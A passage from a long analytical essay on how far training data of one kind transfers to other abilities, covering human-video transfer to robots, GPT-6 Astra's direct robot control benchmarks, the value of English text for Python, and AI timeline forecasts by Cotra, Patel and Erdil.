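| Clearing a table | The objects on it | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows count attempts in which the robot did everything right, the third counts objects, and the last shows how accurately it sorted the eggs. With two colours and two cartons, a robot that ignored colour would sort about half the eggs correctly, so 57% is little better than chance. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts. The dresser's gain of 25 percentage points has a standard error of 10 to 15 points, so it is less certain than it looks, and the agreement between the four jobs is stronger evidence than any single result.

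Kareer and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models that had seen different amounts of robot data in pretraining. One had seen no robot data and had only the image and text training that such models start from. Four others had 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks for the target type of robot. A sixth had all of these combinations plus recordings from many other robots. Human video did not help the models with 0% or 25% of the data, and it may even have made the dresser results worse at low levels of robot data. The models with 75% and 100% benefited clearly, and the one with data from other robots benefited most.

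Egg sorting is the clearest example of extra data of one kind making another kind usable. In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), models trained without human video stopped improving at the task once they had about 60% of the robot data, because no robot recording showed eggs being sorted by colour. But adding more robot data still increased what a model could learn from five hours of human video.

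To look for an explanation, the researchers recorded each network's internal activity as it processed human and robot recordings, and plotted it in two dimensions so that similar patterns lay close together. Without robot pretraining, activity from the human and robot recordings formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. If a network represents a hand reaching for an egg much as it represents a gripper reaching for one, it can apply what it learns about the hand to the gripper.

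This explanation is plausible but unproven. Plots of this kind can distort distances, and the overlap might accompany the learning without causing it. Baherwani and colleagues had stronger evidence about language models because they transplanted attention patterns and saw the ability appear. Nobody has done an equivalent test with robots. The amount of robot data also grew along with its variety, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. A robotics company could separate their effects as Raventós and colleagues did in their regression experiments.

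The human video mostly taught the robot what to do, and did less to improve how it moved. In the dresser task, the share of attempts that failed through a wrong choice, such as putting the hair clip in the wrong place, fell from 62% to 23%. The share that failed through clumsiness rose from 12% to 26%, presumably because the robot now got far enough to make handling errors. Egg packing was the exception, with far fewer handling errors. The video may have helped less with movement partly because the software could not judge how tightly a person's hand was closed, so the model had to learn when to grip from robot recordings alone.

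On the table-clearing task, recordings from a different type of robot helped about as much as human video, and recordings from the target robot helped more than either. Human video therefore seems to work in training like data from another type of robot.

This transfer can come from varied human recordings as well as varied robot data. Helix 2.5, GEN-1 and the models in *EgoScale* learned first from thousands of hours of varied human recordings and then from robots, whereas Kareer and colleagues added only a few hours of human recordings per job. Pretraining included widely varied data in all the successful cases, but these companies also used different models and robots, so the pattern is only suggestive.

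### A new skill or a familiar skill in a new place

If a robot's training data includes many examples of people making beds, making a bed in a strange house is a familiar skill in a new place. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because the robot has to deal with a new room, and it is what a buyer would care about. The skill would count as new only if the task were missing from every stage of training.

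Fitting a duvet into its cover would be a good example. Figure attaches text captions to every recording in Index, so it could find and remove nearly all footage of that job and of similar ones, such as filling pillowcases. It could then pretrain robots on one, two, four and eight portions of the rest, and ask each robot to do the job from an instruction alone. If the robots with the least data never succeeded and those with the most data often did, recordings of other housework would have produced a skill that none of those recordings showed. The researchers should also score each stage, such as finding the corners and pushing them inside, to see whether the skill had improved gradually as the data increased.

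Zheng and colleagues tried an easier version, in which the model gets one robot demonstration of the new task. They pretrained the model on human video, then trained it in a second stage on people and robots doing similar table-top tasks. Given one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, it succeeded 88% of the time. With bottle caps it succeeded 55% of the time. Models that had skipped either stage failed. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), a summary of the same work, shows that the second stage included folding towels, so the robot was adapting a skill it already had, and the human demonstrations had shown it how. Learning from a single robot demonstration is still impressive.

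Kareer and colleagues' robot also learned to sort tools into a toolbox and latch the lids. It had made each movement before, but only the videos of people showed them combined in this way. Because the training data contained the combination, this is transfer from people to robots, not composition in the strict sense.

Generalist makes a bolder claim for GEN-1, that it recovers from errors in ways well outside its training data. When a metal washer slips in the robot's grip, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, wedge it in a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. These recoveries may be outside the hour of robot recordings for that task, but GEN-1 also learned from half a million hours of people at work, and people often drop and regrasp small objects. Generalist would have to search those recordings for similar recoveries before calling the behaviour new.

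## Can one kind of data stand in for another?

Recordings of physical work are slow and expensive to collect, so robot companies want to know how many of them they could replace with other data. A model already trained on plentiful data of one kind may need much less of another, and researchers can measure how much less.

### What English is worth in Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far learning from English text helps a model learn Python, a programming language. They trained some transformers on Python alone. They pretrained others on web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on Python. When a pretrained model reached a certain loss after D_F characters of Python, the researchers worked out how many more characters a model of the same size would have needed without pretraining. This extra amount, D_T, is the value of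 the pretraining expressed as Python. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

where N is the number of parameters, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

By the formula, pretraining a model with 40 million parameters is worth roughly 140 million characters of Python when the model is then given 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. That is 470 times the Python it was given, though Hernandez and colleagues read a figure closer to 1,000 times from their curves for the same case. With ten times as much Python, the pretraining is worth only 1.5 times as much, so the ratio drops to about 70. Making the model ten times larger instead multiplies the value of pretraining by 2.4.

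Pretraining on English helped most when the model was large and had little Python to train on. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with English pretraining than without it. The researchers call this ossification and suggest that the weights had settled into a state from which they could not easily adapt.

Most of the benefit the models got from pretraining probably came from English, not from the small amount of Python that web pages contain. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if it had made up 0.3% of their pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether it had by adding that much Python on purpose. If the text had already contained 0.3%, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so the text probably contained much less Python than that.

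They varied the amount of Python and the size of the model, but not the amount of English. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds that variable:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the irreducible loss, and the exponents are new. G is the transfer gap, which more pretraining can't reduce. Suppose the bracket equals 0.5 and G is 0.1. Unlimited pretraining would then remove four fifths of the reducible loss. If β were 0.3, a developer would need over 200 times as much fine-tuning data to achieve the same reduction. But only more fine-tuning data could reduce the remaining fifth. Robot companies would need to know G for text and robot recordings, because a small gap between English and Python doesn't imply a small gap between text and robot recordings.

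### From text to pictures, and from code to prose

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on text prepares a model to understand pictures. The researchers pretrained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to an image encoder, and gave them a relatively small amount of training on pictures. In over 100 controlled experiments, the ability to reason about pictures came mainly from text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, and kept improving with more of it. Perception depended less on the type of text and more on the image encoder and the training with pictures. Text describing how things look was also important, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off.

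These results are a partial answer to the argument that text leaves out the physical world. Training on text prepared the models to reason about visual input, but it helped much less with perception, which needed an encoder from another source.

Training on code seems to improve performance on ordinary language too. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining with and without code in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54. Performance on code rose twelvefold. The models were small by current standards, but the later work on pictures also found that code taught something useful outside programming.

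Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason for such transfer in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it both depend on the same dog, so networks that get good enough at predicting either should represent the world in similar ways. To test this, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision models.

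The agreement was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. If we list the ten items each network places closest to a given item, a score of 0.16 means the two lists share fewer than two items. That is well above chance in a large collection, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. These scores can also rise for statistical reasons as networks grow, so a fair comparison has to correct for size. Captions also leave out some of what is in their pictures. Two networks could agree completely about which objects resemble each other while only one of them represented how far away an object was, which is information a robot needs.

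### GPT-6 Astra takes control of a robot arm

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model mainly for work such as programming and using a computer. A much harder test of this question came the following week, when an OpenAI robotics employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good.

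Language models had helped run robots since 2022, but mostly as planners. A model might break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software would move the arm. Astra itself chose the gripper's positions. In July, Anthropic had tested earlier models on similar jobs and found that they mostly failed at driving a robot's joints but could do useful work supervising a controller trained for the purpose.

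*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra did simple tasks well from the start, putting a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. But it fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran a much larger test on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Xiaomi's robot model had also scored low. At each turn, Astra received pictures from three cameras and the current position of both arms, and replied with a target for one or both grippers. Ordinary software with no learned components calculated how to move the joints to reach the target, and the next pictures showed Astra the result. Astra could take up to 100 turns per attempt, and its weights never changed. Each fully tested model made 2,100 attempts, 50 at each of 42 tasks.

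The table compares success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard at the time.

| What the tasks test | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
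| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 13.9% | 0.9% |

Astra's lead over DM0.5 is small, and the comparison slightly favours Astra because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring, and nobody reran the specialised models with this text. Astra's uneven performance across tasks is more striking. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, which no specialised model managed, but built a tower in only 2%, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In a task based on mah-jong, Astra could pick out the right tile to play but never completed the task, while a specialised model completed it in 90% of attempts.

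Astra showed a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses in other tests. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave it a different set of tools, and it scored 26.9% on RoboDojo and 76% on another simulated benchmark. They then designed tasks that required little understanding but difficult movements, in which the robot had to turn and shift an object at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11% of them. On real robots, it reliably picked things up and put them down, but its success rate across all tasks was only 40%.

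*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an NVIDIA study in which an agent running Astra completed 74.8% of tasks on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised models. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (虎嗅网, 2026) attributes the 74.8% to Astra working with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and gives 66.3% for Astra in direct control. Codex therefore added 8.5 percentage points, but Astra would have outperformed the specialised models without it.

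### Two months later

The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0 on real two-armed robots. It has 16 tasks, such as finding a hidden marker pen and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, with 30 attempts at each. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, chance could shift an average by a couple of percentage points but not by twenty. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and to spread out a T-shirt. All 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

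*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models across many benchmarks, reports that general language models took the top two places in November. On precision tasks, the leading model's odds rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable progress. Precision was Astra's weak point in September, but given this gain, it is probably not a permanent limit of such models. Playground still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

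### Delay, cost and contact

Astra has to stop and think before it acts, so it is too slow for tasks like catching a falling cup. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) gives an average of 18.56 seconds per decision. A loading step on a BMW production line takes 37 seconds, enough time for about two decisions. In one test, putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. When someone had Astra steer a walking four-legged robot, which needs 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds.

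*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), from the robot company Galbot, found that 50 attempts with Astra controlling the robot directly used 1.13 billion tokens, or nearly 23 million per attempt. Sharing the work with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model, cut token use by almost half. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra could correct π0.5's choice of target and move the gripper into a good starting position, and π0.5 then carried out the movement.

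Speed and cost will presumably improve as developers make models more efficient, but physical contact is a different problem. Astra often understood what to do, yet it approached from a bad angle, lifted to the wrong height or knocked over what it had already built. In hardware tests by Zhang and colleagues, some of its movements damaged equipment. The researchers suspect that Astra lacks a feel for force and collision, but they note that poor vision or awkward controls could cause the same mistakes. Tactile sensors helped Astra correct itself in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, so at least some of its errors came from missing sensory information during the task rather than from missing training.

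Several roboticists therefore expect a division of labour. In one experiment that 虎嗅网 describes, Astra only checked the movements that a specialised model proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new recordings or retraining. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) roboticist Russ Tedrake, cited by O’Shei, argues that companies working on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce.

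### Where the ability came from

Astra is the most impressive case of transfer so far if it learned to move a gripper from text, pictures and code. If OpenAI trained it on recordings of people or robots doing physical tasks, it is comparable to other robot models trained that way and is much weaker evidence that one kind of data can replace another.

Kyle Vedder takes the second position in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder states that Astra was the first publicly released model of its type pretrained on both first-person video of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots, and attributes its ability to control robots to these data. But the only source cited there is an evaluation of the finished model, and such evaluations seldom show what data a model learned from.

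Two articles on 虎嗅网 report, by contrast, that Astra needed no special robot training. They are right that users didn't have to train it, since nobody retrained Astra before connecting it to an arm. Zhang and colleagues likewise required only that nobody fine-tune the model for their test. A model can meet that condition even if its pretraining data included thousands of hours of video of people washing up.

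OpenAI's own account lies somewhere between them. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers expected to advance robotics by building on its video generator, Sora, because making realistic video requires some implicit grasp of how the physical world works. OpenAI's general models, including Astra, then turned out to apply directly to robots. In November the company confirmed that it had broken up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into groups working on general models and products.

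This weakly favours transfer, because people who had trained a model on many robot recordings would not have been very surprised when it could control a robot. But OpenAI had months between January and September to change its plans, and according to 虎嗅网 it had leased a large site for robotics work in March, so it had the means to collect such recordings. It also had financial reasons to close a separate team. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits either explanation.

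The test results are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts on RoboDojo, while Astra, using the same controls, succeeded in 22%. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump, because the benchmark's partial-credit score rose just as steeply, from 1.1 to 29.0. Adding a new kind of training data would produce a jump like this, but so might an ability that appears once a model is good enough at judging distances in pictures. There were signs of gradual progress before Astra. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which successive models completed more of the intermediate steps on another benchmark but finished at most 5.5% of the tasks.

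Astra's pattern of strengths looks more like transfer. It did best on tasks that require understanding an unusual instruction and worst on tasks that require moving well, whereas remote-control recordings would be expected to teach mainly movement. But its slow, stop-and-start controls could also explain the poor movement, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Other companies' models can do this too. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at NVIDIA, rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 slightly above Astra for controlling robots in his team's software, according to 虎嗅网. If the ability depended on a rare ingredient, Anthropic would have had to add it too. That is possible, but general improvement is the simpler explanation.

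Even then, the source would not be text alone. Williams connects Astra's skill at robotics to a large improvement in its three-dimensional modelling, shown by its designs for a house and a car transmission. Placing a gear correctly in a design program gives a model practice in reasoning about position and rotation. Using a computer gives it practice in looking at a picture, choosing a point in it and checking what happened, which is most of what the RoboDojo controls require. This practice is much closer to moving a gripper than reading a novel is, and it comes from acting rather than imitating text.

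Both explanations may be partly right. In the Python experiments, larger pretrained models gained more from a small amount of new data. A few thousand hours of physical recordings could therefore have greatly improved a model as large and broadly trained as Astra, even if they might have done little for a small model trained on nothing else. Varied pretraining similarly let Physical Intelligence's robots learn from a few hours of human video. But Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, so their formula may not apply to robots.

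### Training the same model with and without physical data

A developer could settle the matter by training two models with the same design, size and amount of computation. One would learn from all the data, including first-person video and remote-control recordings. The other would learn from more of the remaining data in place of the video and recordings. Both would then control the same robots through the same software.

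If the copy without recordings did nearly as well, transfer would explain Astra's performance. If it did only as well as GPT-5.5, Vedder would be right about the cause, however strong or weak the evidence for his claim about the data. A mixed result seems more likely, so the researchers should score understanding and movement separately. For example, the copy without recordings might solve the equation as often as the other copy but drop more blocks.

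Doing this at Astra's size would be very expensive, but two small models might both score close to zero, which would make the comparison uninformative. The researchers could avoid this by fine-tuning both copies on robot recordings and counting how many hours of recordings each needs to reach a set success rate, such as 50%. If one needed 100 hours and the other 1,000, the physical pretraining would have saved 900 hours on those tasks. Comparing the copy pretrained without physical recordings with an untrained network would measure the value of text, pictures and code in the same unit.

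Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would test the claim that transfer grows with scale. If the claim is true, larger models pretrained without physical data should need fewer hours of robot recordings. To find the transfer gap, the researchers would hold model size fixed and increase the non-physical pretraining data. If the hours needed levelled off well above zero, robots would still need their own recordings, however much text developers collected.

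Removing all physical data is probably impossible, since ordinary web video shows people cooking and public code includes robot simulators. It is easier to add known amounts, as Hernandez and colleagues did with Python. Training models with 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of added recordings would show whether a trace is enough to produce the ability.

The robot tests should also be new to both copies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a suitable format. A model practises each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Comparing scores before and after practice would show whether physical pretraining gives a model skills from the start or mainly helps it learn from its mistakes.

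OpenAI could answer part of the question much sooner by publishing a list of what Astra trained on. The list would show whether Vedder is right about the recordings, but not how much they contributed.

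## How forecasts depend on the answer

To predict when AI will gain an ability, a forecaster has to decide what to extrapolate. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If more data of the kinds already in use is enough to produce the ability, the forecaster can extend that trend. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion then implies that the data should roughly double each year.

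If each skill needs its own data, a forecaster has to estimate the cost of each skill separately. Suppose the data for one skill takes 1,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. Data for ten thousand such skills would cost $1 billion, which a large AI company could afford. But many skills differ from one workplace to the next, and nobody could list them all in advance.

If the variety of the data determines how fast a model gains capabilities, a forecaster has to count new patterns. Given the data exponent for text, Michaud and colleagues' quantization model implies that a model learns about 55% more skills each time its training text doubles, provided the new text is as varied as the old. A company that doubled its recordings by filming the same kitchens again would gain much less.

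### Horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built this question into a forecast in 2020. Her report, which Cotra presented in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a model capable of transforming the economy, using the human brain as a guide to the model's size. The answer depends heavily on the effective horizon length. This is how long a model has to work, in seconds at a human pace, before anyone can tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. In simplified form,

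C = F × H × n

where C is the computation needed for training, F is the number of operations per second of work, H is the horizon length and n is the number of examples. With F and n fixed, a task that takes an hour to judge needs 3,600 times as much computation as one that takes a second.

Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while a research project might have a horizon of months. H stays small if a model can learn nearly everything from predicting words and then needs only a little practice at projects. But if it can learn to run projects only by working on them, each example takes months of work.

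Cotra's typical estimate with 2020 methods was about 3 × 10^34 operations for horizons of hours or days and 10^38 for months or years. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years and that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half. At those rates and with constant spending, closing the gap between the two estimates would take about 13 years. At the 4.3-fold annual growth that Our World in Data reports, it would take less than six. Cotra averaged over several such assumptions and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She warned that the numbers were still in flux.

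GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation in the same database, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's estimate for horizons of hours or days is still about four million times higher, even after adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress at the rate she assumed. Astra is not transformative in her sense, so her estimate could still be right. But OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem this autumn in 88 hours, which is surprising if long tasks require long training examples. One explanation is that mathematics has a shorter horizon than it seems to, because a proof checker can verify each step before the proof is finished.

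Newer forecasts have a similar weak point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. It notes that all the tasks in one of its collections are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. The AI Futures Project based a prominent forecast on these measurements. That forecast is highly sensitive to how much the growth in task length will speed up, and there is little data on that.

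### Why Patel changed his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treated the way laboratories buy data as evidence about how well their models generalise. An industry had grown up to create practice tasks that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, this spending would be pointless, so the laboratories evidently did not expect that soon.

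He made the same argument about robots. A person can learn to operate today's robot arms by remote control with very little practice, so the arms are good enough, and robots need a better way of learning. Without one, companies have to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. He also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared hiring experts to write examples with the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers coded experts' rules directly.

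Patel agreed that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for common tools such as browsers, but not for most work. A biologist had told him about deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that they could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every such task. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

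By November 2026, Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He gives two main reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). One is how quickly AI went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. The other is that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at. A researcher can try a change and measure whether training improves, without a new theory to explain it. Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up this research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, mostly because it used AI.

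Patel still doubts that models generalise well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. In 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability, but he now thinks it could. On this argument, data from one checkable field could indirectly lead to abilities in all the others, by producing an AI that invents better ways to learn.

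Cindy Wu, a critic he answers there, objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measurable ones and building data for them. Patel replies that machine-learning researchers improve pretraining data mainly by filtering it and generating synthetic text, which doesn't require experts in other subjects. He bases this on an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7, judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests.

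Most of that gain cannot have come from having more data. With 10^19 operations, a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommend would train on about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 dataset already had 9 billion. The newer data must have been better or more varied, so a forecast based only on the number of tokens would miss most of the gain. Patel and Han caution that large models may benefit less from careful selection. The study also covers only pretraining, so it does not address Wu's objection about the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

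### Erdil's case for a slower pace

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people are too confident in this feedback loop. AI systems would repeatedly improve AI research with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it ran out. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence too weak to justify a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%, since he expects models' need for so much data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

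This is partly a disagreement about what models can still learn from existing data. A better algorithm might extract a general method that today's models have only partly learned from the same text. It could not extract measurements that nobody had recorded, and better software would not make robots collect them faster. Tom Davidson, however, argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that data bottlenecks would not stop the loop.

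Erdil has also changed his forecast. In 2025 he told Patel that human-level AI was three decades away, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his estimate as 30 to 35 years or more. His median for full automation is now 2040.

### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the supply of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once. They expected developers to run out between 2026 and 2032.

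Demand for training text may already be close to Epoch's estimate of the supply. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would use 200 trillion tokens, two thirds of Epoch's estimate.

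Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured what repetition adds in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using about 400 training runs. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes over them, the text is worth as much as

D′ = U + 15.4 · U · (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

tokens of fresh text.

| Total passes | Value, as a multiple of one pass |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
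| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as having four times as much text, but no amount of repetition helps more than having about 16 times as much. Qin and colleagues compared small models of different sizes and found a lower ceiling for the larger ones, so the ceiling may also be lower for the largest models. Patel and Han also point to evidence that dozens of passes over carefully selected text work less well than training on a larger, rougher collection. They consider how far synthetic text can extend the supply a crucial question, but they did not test it.

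### The price of physical data

Web text was almost free, but companies have to pay for most recordings of physical work. Figure's 43,000 hours of raw video a day add up to about 16 million hours a year, which would cost about $310 million at an assumed $20 an hour. To record as much with remote-controlled robots in eight-hour shifts, a company would need more than 5,000 robots and an operator for each.

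The rate of data collection matters as much as its price. In *EgoScale*, each doubling of the data reduced prediction error by about the same amount. If a company collects 16 million hours every year, its second year doubles the total, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Steady progress would require collection to grow exponentially, as computation has. A forecaster who extended the computation curve to robots without checking whether collection was growing this way would be too optimistic, unless general models such as GPT-6 Astra turn out to need very few recordings.

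### How past predictions fared

Sceptics have often been wrong about particular abilities. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table moves an object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

Forecasters with no stake in the argument also underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50%. Google's Minerva reached that score by choosing the most common answer from many attempts, and scored 34% without doing so. Minerva was Google's general language model PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. PaLM alone scored 9%. People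 who had predicted rapid progress were right, but most of the gain came from adding relevant data, not from adding more general data.

Predictions about running out of text have come too early. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, and Sutskever announced "peak data" in 2024. Since then pretraining progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster.

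In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* likewise reports that OpenAI built its flagship models on GPT-4o for 18 months and got its gains from reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI's earlier slowdown came from an engineering failure rather than a shortage of text. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could also have lowered it.

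Forecasts based on pretraining loss alone can miss improvements in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### What to watch for

In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. For this question, how developers achieve these abilities would matter more than whether they do. If a model mastered the games without having been trained on any, that would favour the view that existing data is enough. If it needed training on hundreds of different games but could then beat the rest, the variety of its training would better explain the result. If it kept failing at each new genre until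 someone built training tasks for it, forecasters should go back to predicting each ability separately.

Spending is another sign. If laboratories stopped buying practice tasks for particular software programs while their models kept improving at unfamiliar ones, Patel's 2025 argument would no longer apply. If spending on these tasks grew in proportion to the number of jobs models can do, the argument would still hold. Prices would also show how much buyers value variety, since those who value it would pay much more for an hour of data from a shipyard than for another hour of data from washing up.

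Patel suggests a harder test, which is to see how quickly an AI trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. Its training data would contain neither the theory nor problems that assume it. Developers would have to let it make its own observations or give it the later measurements that Einstein's theory explains, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit. If it succeeded only with those measurements, that would show which part of the discovery needed new data.
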